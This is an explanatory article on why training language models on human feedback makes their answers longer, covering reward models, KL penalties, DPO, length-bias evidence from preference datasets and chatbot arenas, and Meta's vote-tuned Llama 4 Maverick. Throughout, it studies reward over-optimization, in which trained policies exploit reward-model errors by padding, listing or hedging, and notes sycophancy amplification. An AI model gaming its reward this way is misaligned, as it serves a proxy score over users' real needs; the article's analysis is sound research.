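# Do people prefer longer AI answers, or do reward models only think so? Length in reinforcement learning from human feedback

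## Why training on human feedback makes answers longer: the process and the competing explanations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. Raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters preferred the model trained this way to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

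Training on human feedback also tends to make answers longer. In one question-answering experiment in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Length drift, the increase in average answer length during preference training, is still a concern. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark for measuring over-long chatbot answers.

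In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes. The people who ranked answers for training "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and the training process had "well-known over-optimization issues", meaning that it pushed too hard on an imperfect measure of what people want. OpenAI did not estimate how much each cause contributed. The first is also ambiguous, because answers that look more comprehensive often are more comprehensive.

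In a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, said that people do often like "big info dumps". He said it was "not completely clear" how much of the chatbot style was a quirk of training and how much was what people want.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The starting model is a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. Papers call it the SFT model, for supervised fine-tuning. For the method that ChatGPT inherited, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had its trainers rank alternative replies to a message from a conversation.

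The reward model is trained on data that record which answer in each pair the rater chose, but not why. A rater who chose the longer answer for its extra facts and one who chose it for its length leave the same record.

The reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number, R. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into contest results, links those numbers to choices:

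P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each should win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log P(winner beats loser). This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A two-point lead for the rejected answer adds about 2.1 to the loss, compared with 0.13 for the same lead for the chosen answer.

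No reward model can predict these choices perfectly, because raters disagree. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy. Even with accuracy this close to the rate of human agreement, a reward model could still make most of its mistakes in favor of the longer answer, and the accuracy figure would not show it.

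Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model in training is now called the policy, which is to say a probability distribution over possible answers. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads the answers at this stage. The quantity that training maximizes is the average of

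R(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer and π_start is the probability under the starting model. The subtracted part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of answer on which the reward model trained. The penalty can be light. At the setting that Ouyang and colleagues used, β = 0.02, making an answer ten times more likely costs less than a twentieth of a point, which is one reason why a slight preference for length can grow into a large one.

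*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which OpenAI's launch post cites, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the smaller models. As the policy trained, the gold model's score for its answers rose and then fell.

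In that design the gold model is right by definition, so any harm must come from the gap between the reward model and the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between the labels and what people intend. OpenAI's two complaints about ChatGPT concern one gap each.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes the known formula for the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalized objective and solves it for the reward. Any policy is the best solution for some reward, namely β × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer)), plus a term that depends only on the question and cancels when two answers to it are compared. Substituting this expression for R in the Bradley-Terry formula lets the policy learn directly from the recorded comparisons. Each training step makes the winning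 answer more likely and the losing one less likely, and the change is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the two in the wrong order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reinforcement learning loop or separate reward model, but its policy still contains an implicit reward. That reward can have the same errors as a reward model, including relying on length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in quality with direct methods.

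### Three explanations and one question about milk

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I freeze milk?" Here are three possible answers:

- Terse: "Yes, you can freeze milk."
- Detailed: "Yes. Pour a little out first, because milk expands as it freezes. Thaw it in the fridge, and shake it before use, since the fat separates."
- Padded: "Yes, you can freeze milk. Many people wonder about this, and the good news is that freezing milk is possible. So go ahead and freeze it."

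The detailed and padded answers have 26 words each. Only the detailed one would save anyone from a burst bottle.

The better-content explanation is that raters choose longer answers because the added text is useful. They value detail but not padding, and the reward model learns the same preference. If so, answers get longer mostly as a side effect of getting better.

According to the rater-shortcut explanation, raters choose longer answers even when the added text contains nothing useful, perhaps because they skim or take length as a sign of effort. If so, a reward model that favors padded answers is correctly predicting what raters choose.

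The reward-model-shortcut explanation is that the reward model gives length more weight than the raters did when they made the choices it was trained to predict. It scores a padded answer above a terse one when the raters would prefer the terse one or have no preference.

| Pair | Better content | Rater shortcut | Reward-model shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed or terse | Raters and reward model choose detailed | Raters and reward model choose detailed | Raters and reward model choose detailed |
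| Padded or terse | Both choose terse, or are indifferent | Both choose padded | Raters choose terse or are indifferent; reward model chooses padded |
| Detailed or padded | Both choose detailed | Near tie, if length is all that counts | Raters choose detailed; reward model near a tie, if length is all it has learned |

To test the explanations, raters need to choose between padded and terse answers, because every explanation predicts the same result when the choice is between detailed and terse ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests both choices on LLM judges, which are language models prompted to choose between two answers in place of a human rater. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter without adding facts, while in other pairs the longer answer is more complete. Three of the five judges leaned toward the empty elaborations and Claude leaned slightly against them, but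 all four picked the more complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore recognize content and still reward padding. Human raters might do both too, but these results don't show whether they do.

A reward model can learn to favor length even when raters are careful. If every pair in the training data sets a detailed answer against a terse one, "prefer more information" and "prefer more words" fit the data equally well, and a word count is probably the easier rule to learn. Gao and colleagues use almost the same example, in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better, the reward model picks up on length, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better. They add that they had seen trained policies give very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. More data of the same kind would not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026)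 explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample, so an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

More than one explanation can be true at once, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributes. Suppose raters choose the padded answer over the terse one 55% of the time (an invented figure). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. If the reward model scores the padded answer 1.4 points higher, it predicts that raters will choose it 80% of the time. The raters' preference accounts for 0.2 points of that lead, and the reward model's error accounts for the other 1.2.

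Ouyang and colleagues asked their trained model what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could accurately predict this, discussed the weight and density of the cannonball among other factors, and only at the end said that the pumpkin might break. They suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain things, so raters rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same. They did not test this. If they were right, the hedging made the answer longer, and neither the raters nor the reward model had to prefer length itself.

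### Why it matters which explanation is right

A reward model that predicted raters' choices as well as possible would remove the reward-model shortcut but not the rater shortcut. If raters choose padded answers, a better reward model will reproduce that choice more reliably.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, so these changes can help if the reward model fails to capture what the labels express. If the labels themselves are the problem, these changes don't help, and a developer has to change what the raters do, through their instructions or the time they get, or else overrule them. Written instructions may not be enough. The guidance that Ouyang and colleagues gave raters for their final evaluations already listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being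 helpful. If raters prefer longer answers because the content is better, there is little to fix, and shortening the answers makes them worse.

Subtracting points for length acts on all three causes at once, which may not be an advantage. When Lamparth and colleagues tried it, answers got shorter as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

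Researchers have sometimes assumed that longer answers score higher because of their length rather than their content. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that a reward model gave higher scores to longer answers across 4,000 outputs, and treats this as contrary to human intent because length alone should not determine how helpful an answer is. That premise is right, but score and length would also be strongly correlated if longer answers had better content, so the correlation cannot show which explanation is correct. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing length bias, is more careful and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Singhal and colleagues, who identify reward models as the dominant source of the problem, also grant that optimizing for length may be legitimate where it adds information.

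### What "equal quality" could mean

To call a preference for length a bias is to claim that the longer answer was no better. No better in what respect?

One standard is that length should not change the reward when correctness stays the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies this standard to grade-school math problems and expressly does not require rewards to ignore length everywhere. The standard suits arithmetic, where the answer is a number. Applied strictly to the milk question, it would wrongly give the terse and detailed answers the same reward because both are correct, even though the detailed one is clearly more useful.

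Another standard is the amount of information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and is supposed not to depend on length, and "information mass", which usually grows with length. The paper measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and made it lose more often than it won.

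That is decent evidence that GPT-4 was not just counting words. It is weaker evidence about ordinary padding, because an answer pasted three times looks broken and a judge might reject it for that alone. Unpredictable text is also not necessarily useful. A paragraph on the history of dairy farming would add plenty of information to the milk answer without making it more helpful. Hu and colleagues did test answers full of broad, unrelated detail, and these lost too, but they attribute the loss to desirability, a category that ends up covering whatever information mass fails to explain.

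A third standard is usefulness to the reader, counting the time it takes to read the answer. This is probably what most people mean by quality, but it requires weighing conciseness against coverage. Stiennon and colleagues observed that a shorter or a longer summary might be better depending on how one makes that trade-off, which they called an arbitrary decision. In RLHF, a paid rater makes it, and the rater is usually not the person who asked the question.

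Added text is hard to separate from added information under any of these standards, because the two rise together in ordinary answers. Researchers can write counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ in length and as little else as possible, but something else nearly always changes. Repetition makes an answer clumsier, and cutting words can remove a qualification that mattered. A restatement that an expert doesn't need may help a beginner understand the point.

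Schulman told Patel that raters typically judge one message at a time, so a brief reply that asks a clarifying question looks incomplete beside one that covers every possibility, even if the brief reply would have led to a better conversation. He also suspected that preferences depend on how fast the text appears. People watching an answer arrive word by word want it to get to the point, but they may not mind boilerplate they can skim if the whole answer appears at once.

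## How a slight preference for length can produce a large increase

Training against a reward model that matches the raters perfectly can more than double the length of answers, even when the raters' preference for length barely shows in their choices. Longer answers after training therefore do not prove that the reward model is wrong.

In the earlier milk example, 55% of raters prefer the padded answer to the terse one, and the reward model correctly scores it 0.2 points higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.04, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the padded answer about 150 times as often as the terse one, which makes it 99% of the policy's answers.

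Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two answers, for both RLHF and DPO. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The result is correct by the measure that training uses, because if raters choose the padded answer more often than not, a policy wins the most comparisons by giving it every time.

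### From a score to a length

For a single question, the KL-penalized objective is a sum over the possible answers y:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_start(y))

The probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That requires the quantity

R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_start(y))

to have the same value, c, for every answer. Solving for π gives

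π(y) = π_start(y) × exp(R(y)/β) × exp(−c/β)

The last factor only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the same result with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as exponentially tilting the starting model.

Now let the reward depend only on length, rising by g points per token, so that R = gL for an answer of L tokens. All answers of the same length get the same factor, exp(gL/β). If the starting lengths are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new distribution of lengths is proportional to

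exp(−(L − μ)² / (2σ²)) × exp(gL/β)

Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

−(L − (μ + gσ²/β))² / (2σ²) + terms without L

This is another normal curve with the same spread, and its mean is μ + gσ²/β.

The formula can hold approximately even when lengths don't follow a normal curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but its theorem covers any feature of an answer. When training is light, the average shift in a feature is approximately its covariance with the reward among the starting model's answers, divided by β. For length and a reward of gL, that covariance is gσ², so the shift is again gσ²/β.

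### An illustrative example

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not a fit to any experiment. In one set of human comparisons that Singhal and colleagues analyzed, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Suppose the typical gap between the two answers was 100 tokens. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 55.7% into a lead of log(0.557/0.443) = 0.229 points, so g = 0.229/100 = 0.00229 points per token. With μ = 100, σ = 50 and β = 0.04, the mean rises by

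0.00229 × 50² / 0.04 ≈ 143 tokens

and the average answer goes from 100 tokens to 243. That is a shift of almost three standard deviations for very little reward. A 243-token answer scores only 0.33 points more than a 100-token one, which means that raters should prefer it 58% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β and σ. This table shows the increase in tokens for other values, with g unchanged:

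| | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 143 | 572 | 2,290 |
| β = 0.04 | 36 | 143 | 572 |
| β = 0.1 | 14 | 57 | 229 |

Doubling σ has the same effect as dividing β by four. The spread matters so much because training raises or lowers the probability of answers the starting model already gives. If the starting model rarely varies the length of its answers, training has little variation to amplify.

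The close match with the question-answering experiment by Singhal and colleagues, where answers grew to 230 tokens at the same β, is mostly luck. The formula uses the spread among answers to the same question, σ, and their results suggest that it was smaller than 50 tokens. When they drew eight answers per question from the starting model and kept the longest, those averaged 141 tokens. The longest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so σ was probably nearer 29, which lowers the predicted increase to 48 tokens. That is 82 tokens below the observed increase, but the shortfall doesn't necessarily come from the reward model. The 100-token gap was also a guess, and a gap of 37 tokens would bring the prediction back up to 130.

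The formula also predicts that tripling β cuts the increase to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β in the same experiment, the increase fell from 130 tokens to 20, well below a third. On a set of synthetic conversations, it rose slightly, from 35 tokens to 38. One likely reason is that the formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and PPO only approximates that endpoint, as Shapira and colleagues point out.

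### Where the straight line fails

The example assumes that every extra token is worth as much as the last. This is unrealistic for very long answers. At 0.00229 points per token, raters would choose a 2,100-token answer about freezing milk over a 100-token one 99% of the time, though few people would want that much detail.

Real preferences must flatten at some length and then reverse, and flattening alone greatly reduces the increase. If the reward in the example stops rising at 100 tokens and all the other numbers stay the same, the mean increases by about 29 tokens instead of 143, because training discourages short answers without favoring very long ones.

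*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* offers some evidence that the effect of length flattens as answers get longer. The researchers trained reward models on human choices between chatbot replies and fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between length and score. The score rose in almost a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off, and in some cases dipped slightly. The curve describes reward models, so it is only indirect evidence about people, and it covers only the kinds of answers in the dataset.

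A policy in training soon writes answers longer than most of those in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a simple type of network, built from units called ReLUs, quickly approaches a straight line outside the range of its training data. If reward models behave similarly, one that learned from short answers, where longer really was better, would keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which raters stopped preferring them.

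*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the proof does not automatically extend to the smoother units that networks use in practice, and reports a case in which reasoning from a single unit gave the wrong prediction for the whole network. A reward model also takes text as input, not a token count, so there is no simple way to define "outside the training range" for it. The theory gives reason to suspect the effect, but evidence for it has to come from trained models.

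In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues looked for this in models trained with DPO. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in their dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in their summarization data. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

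Park and colleagues then checked whether the implicit reward that DPO learns correlates with length. Among answers from the dataset, the correlation was little or none. Among the trained policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. They conclude that extrapolation drives the growth in length. But some of the correlation in the policy's own answers would appear anyway. The implicit reward adds up one term per token, and on text the policy wrote, each term is positive on average, so longer answers tend to have a higher total.

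In one of Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point and did not improve as answers kept getting longer. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so if the win rate did not improve even with GPT-4 as the judge, the later growth probably did not come from better content.

Smaller models may be more prone to this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the variance in implicit reward for the smallest model than for the other two, and it explained more when the KL constraint was tighter. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from its starting point,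 relies on simple features such as length. Their test also used the policies' own answers, so the same caution applies.

### Would several reward models catch the mistake?

If a reward model extrapolates badly, others trained separately might make different mistakes, and combining their scores could cancel the errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, turned each into a reward model, and combined the reward models into ensembles of five. The individual reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons but disagreed much more about answers from trained policies.

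The ensembles improved quality overall. The researchers drew many summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model rated the summary picked using an ensemble above the starting model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the summary picked using a single reward model.

Ensembles of reward models did not stop summaries from getting longer. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the average summary had doubled in length and was much longer than those in either group. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good for detecting uncertainty about close calls but not about answers unlike anything in the training data, because all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

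In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers from ordinary PPO and from one ensemble method both approached the maximum length the model could generate. A more conservative ensemble method produced shorter answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the longer summaries to exploitation of reward-model errors. They may be right, but a small preference for length that the reward models had learned correctly could also double the length. The agreement within the ensemble doesn't settle the question, because the five reward models would agree whether they shared a mistake or had all learned what raters really prefer.

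Their result about lists is better evidence of error. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training, the share was around 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Raters had shown no overall preference for lists that training could amplify, so the reward models must have been responding to something else, either a quirk of their own or a quality often found alongside lists.

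Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source text, the summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

### Why comparisons cannot settle the question

One reward model could give g points for every token, while another gives 50g points for every useful fact and nothing for length. If every answer in the comparisons contains one useful fact per 50 tokens, each answer gets the same score from both models, so they fit the data equally well, like the two rules in the milk example.

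A reward model that counts tokens and one that counts facts also produce the same increase in length, as long as longer answers from the starting model contain more facts. This follows from Shapira and colleagues' covariance result, which depends on whether length and reward rise together, whatever the reason. The two models differ only on answers that break this pattern, such as padded ones, which score well with the token counter and badly with the fact counter. If the starting model sometimes pads, training with the token counter makes padding more common, while training with the fact counter makes it rarer. Because other features tend to accompany length, a penalty on length can push training toward one of them instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

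It can be hard to tell from how often longer answers win whether training will make answers longer or shorter. Shapira and colleagues show that, under light training, the direction depends on the average log-odds of the longer answer winning rather than the average win rate. Suppose longer answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the longer answer rambles badly. They win 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.1). Light training against a reward that fits these choices would make answers shorter. Heavier training would make them longer, because the rambling answers would soon disappear and the mild preference for the remaining long answers would then have the larger effect.

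A reward model can also make answers grow too much without misjudging length in particular. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by that constant. A reward model that doubles every difference in score still ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy does not change, but the average answer in the example above would grow by 286 tokens instead of 143.

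## What recorded human choices show about length

Recorded human choices favor longer answers, but often only slightly. A simple way to measure this is to check how often the length heuristic, which always picks the longer answer, matches the recorded preference. Singhal and colleagues did this for three datasets that developers use to train reward models.

| Dataset | Source of the preference | Average answer | Longer answer preferred |
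|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 169 tokens | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 236 tokens | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Machine-generated | 45 tokens | 63.1% |

Only the WebGPT figure comes from people comparing two answers directly. The Stack Exchange data pair two answers to a technical question and count the one with more upvotes as preferred, though many voters may have read only one of them. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the rejected one is whichever came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so no person chose between them. The 63.1% therefore shows that a model tends to write less when told to be unhelpful. A reward model trained on these pairs can still learn to favor length.

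The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT predicted 61.5% of the choices, so comparing lengths beats chance by about half as much as a trained language model does. That may reflect how hard these choices are to predict more than it reflects the role of length. The length heuristic also treats a gap of five tokens the same as a gap of five hundred, so comparing its accuracy across datasets is risky.

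Chosen answers are also only slightly longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about which reply is more helpful or less harmful. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports averages of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, a gap of about three words, with medians of 739 and 716. These counts probably include earlier turns of the conversation, since the sample rows in the paper are whole dialogues. Because both sides share those turns, including them wouldn't change the 16-character gap, but would make it look smaller relative to the reply.

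In one of those dialogues, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. In the 50-word chosen reply, the assistant suggests deep breaths and mindfulness. In the 20-word rejected reply, it is glad that the user is enjoying the alcohol and asks a question. The length heuristic correctly predicts this choice, but the content of the replies could explain it without any preference for longer answers.

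The average could also be small because opposite preferences partly cancel out. Raters might favor longer replies when they judge helpfulness and shorter ones when they judge harmlessness, where a brief refusal can be the best reply.

### Comparisons during people's own conversations

WebGPT's raters judged answers to questions that other people had asked. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons made in conditions closer to ordinary use. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, has a chat application where people can talk to many models. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which the user can decline before seeing any answers. If the user accepts, the application shows two answers side by side, one from the model already in the conversation and one from a rival, with both names hidden. The user picks the left answer, the right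 answer, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning answer, so the user has some reason to choose carefully.

An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Assuming an answer's side of the screen made no difference, the remaining 13% or so of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of those with a winner. For its rankings, Scale AI counts either kind of tie as half a win for each model.

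Ties also matter for the other records. Someone who finds the padded milk answer no better than the terse one would presumably press "both good". Dropping ties from a dataset removes that judgment and makes any preference for length look stronger in the remaining comparisons.

The Showdown figures look dramatic partly because the difference in length is so large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 77% win rate corresponds to a lead of 1.2 points, or about 0.0006 points per extra token. That is roughly a quarter of the slope in the earlier worked example. Using the smaller slope there would lengthen the average answer by 38 tokens instead of 143. If the slope were constant, an answer 100 tokens longer than the other would win only 51.5% of the comparisons that had a winner.

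Two answers that differ by 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, are unlikely to be padded and terse versions of the same thing. One model may have written a complete program and the other only an outline of one.

Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person one account. Their median age is 31, and about a third live in Asia and a quarter in North America. Scale AI worked out education levels from users' résumés, and the report puts the share with a college degree at 88.6%, although its definitions also count current students. Most people never give a chatbot company their résumé, so these users are probably not typical. Most were not heavy voters, though, since about 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer. Most of their prompts were conversational, and 12.4% were about coding.

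To control for length, Scale AI added the difference in token count to the Bradley-Terry formula, which can then attribute part of a win to length instead of crediting all of it to the model. Several models changed places:

| Model | Rank without length control | Rank with length control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 |
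| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank. The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the furthest.

If Gemini's longer answers were also more complete, controlling for length took away credit they deserved. Scale AI's conclusion that Gemini's original ranking was partly due to "a user bias for longer responses" therefore doesn't follow.

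Scale AI also found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Hardly anyone likes waiting, so loading time is probably a proxy for something else. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of deeper thought, or that some factor outside its model explains the pattern. Length could also be a proxy, which is a good reason for caution about its apparent effect.

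### Llama 4 Maverick: a model tuned for votes

Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, a different version competed in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed this in its launch announcement, which credited a score of 1417 on the arena to "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). After users noticed differences between the two versions, the arena's operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison also quotes on his blog, they said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

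According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), answers in the released comparisons were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Feedback Forensics*. They gave the same prompts to the public version of Maverick and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the two versions' answers trait by trait. A trait's score is the share of pairs in which the arena version showed more of it, minus the share in which the public version did.

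The verbosity score was 0.97, which means Gemini judged the arena version wordier in at least 97% of pairs. The arena version also used more bold and italic text (0.96) and a more enthusiastic tone (0.95).

The experimental version reached second place in the arena, but the public version ranked 32nd when it entered a few days later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on Patel's podcast, as quoted by Willison, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He said that the released version had no such tuning.

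People cast these votes, so errors in a reward model cannot explain the high rank. Visitors liked the experimental version, but possibly for something other than its length. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the arena, had introduced style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. With this adjustment, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, still far above the other version's 32nd. If the adjustment worked well, most of the gap between the versions came from something other than length and formatting. But it may not have worked well, and The Decoder notes that the score differences between models were often marginal, so a large gap in rank can reflect a small gap in votes.

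Enthusiasm may also explain some of the votes. Arena, as the company behind the site is now called, found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The experimental Maverick also dropped in the rankings when the analysis controlled for tone and emoji along with style. Arena cautions that its data are observational, so the cheerful answers may have won because they were better. The Maverick case shows that human voters can prefer a much wordier model, but not how many of its votes were due to length.

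### Why paid raters, volunteers and upvoters may differ

Paid raters usually have no use for the answers they compare. They can still easily recognize thoroughness, and easily defend choosing it if a supervisor checks their work, but it is harder for them to judge whether an answer would have helped the person who asked. However, raters have instructions, and their employer can insist that they read carefully.

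Arena volunteers usually ask their own questions, so they have a better idea of what they wanted. But they can vote after only glancing at the answers. They also choose to take part, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may like long answers more than most people do.

Upvoters on Stack Exchange may have tried the solution before voting, which is a better test of usefulness than reading two answers side by side. But an answer posted early has more time to collect votes, and an author who knows the subject well may write an answer that is both longer and more accurate. The 59.6% figure could reflect usefulness, posting time or the author's expertise.

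Findeis and colleagues also applied their score to datasets of human choices, where it is roughly the share of pairs in which people chose the wordier answer minus the share in which they chose the less wordy one. The score was 0.16 for 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, which would be a 58% to 42% split if every pair had a winner and a clearly wordier answer. They found a similar preference for wordier answers in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial topics and values.

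In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs. They preferred wordy answers more strongly than the arena's volunteers did, with scores of 0.37 in both sets of non-expert judgments and 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert sets. But they judged different answers to different prompts than the volunteers did, so the gap may have nothing to do with the kind of rater.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is cleaner because both groups judged the same pairs of answers. Experts chose the wordier answer about three percentage points less often than non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb, which would fit the rater-shortcut explanation. Experts may also need less explanation.

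Expertise removed only a small part of the preference for longer answers. Either experts rely on length as a shortcut nearly as much as non-experts do, or most of the preference has another cause, and useful content is the obvious candidate.

### Length, content and the model behind the answer

Suppose one chatbot writes long answers and also makes fewer mistakes than its rivals. Its wins will make length look popular even if no voter cares about length. This problem affects any record of votes between different models, including Showdown and the arenas.

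Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, try to account for differences between models using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. Their formula gives each of 116 models its own strength and estimates how length, formatting and vocabulary relate to winning beyond that. Most of the voters' apparent preference for long sentences turned out to be a preference for certain models that wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in average sentence length went with 23.7% higher odds of winning when the formula left out the model strengths, but only 2.3% higher odds when it included them.

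Some of the association with total length remained. An answer that was longer than its rival by one standard deviation of the length gaps between paired answers had 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 52%. The estimate fell to 5.0% when Zilinskas and colleagues included only pairs of models that the site had picked at random, not those that users had picked themselves.

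Extra length mattered much more when answers were short. The odds of winning increased by 44.6% for answers below the median length of 691 tokens and by 6.3% for those above it, equivalent to winning 59% and 51.5% of otherwise even contests. The earlier evidence that the effect of length flattens came from reward models, and these human votes show a similar pattern.

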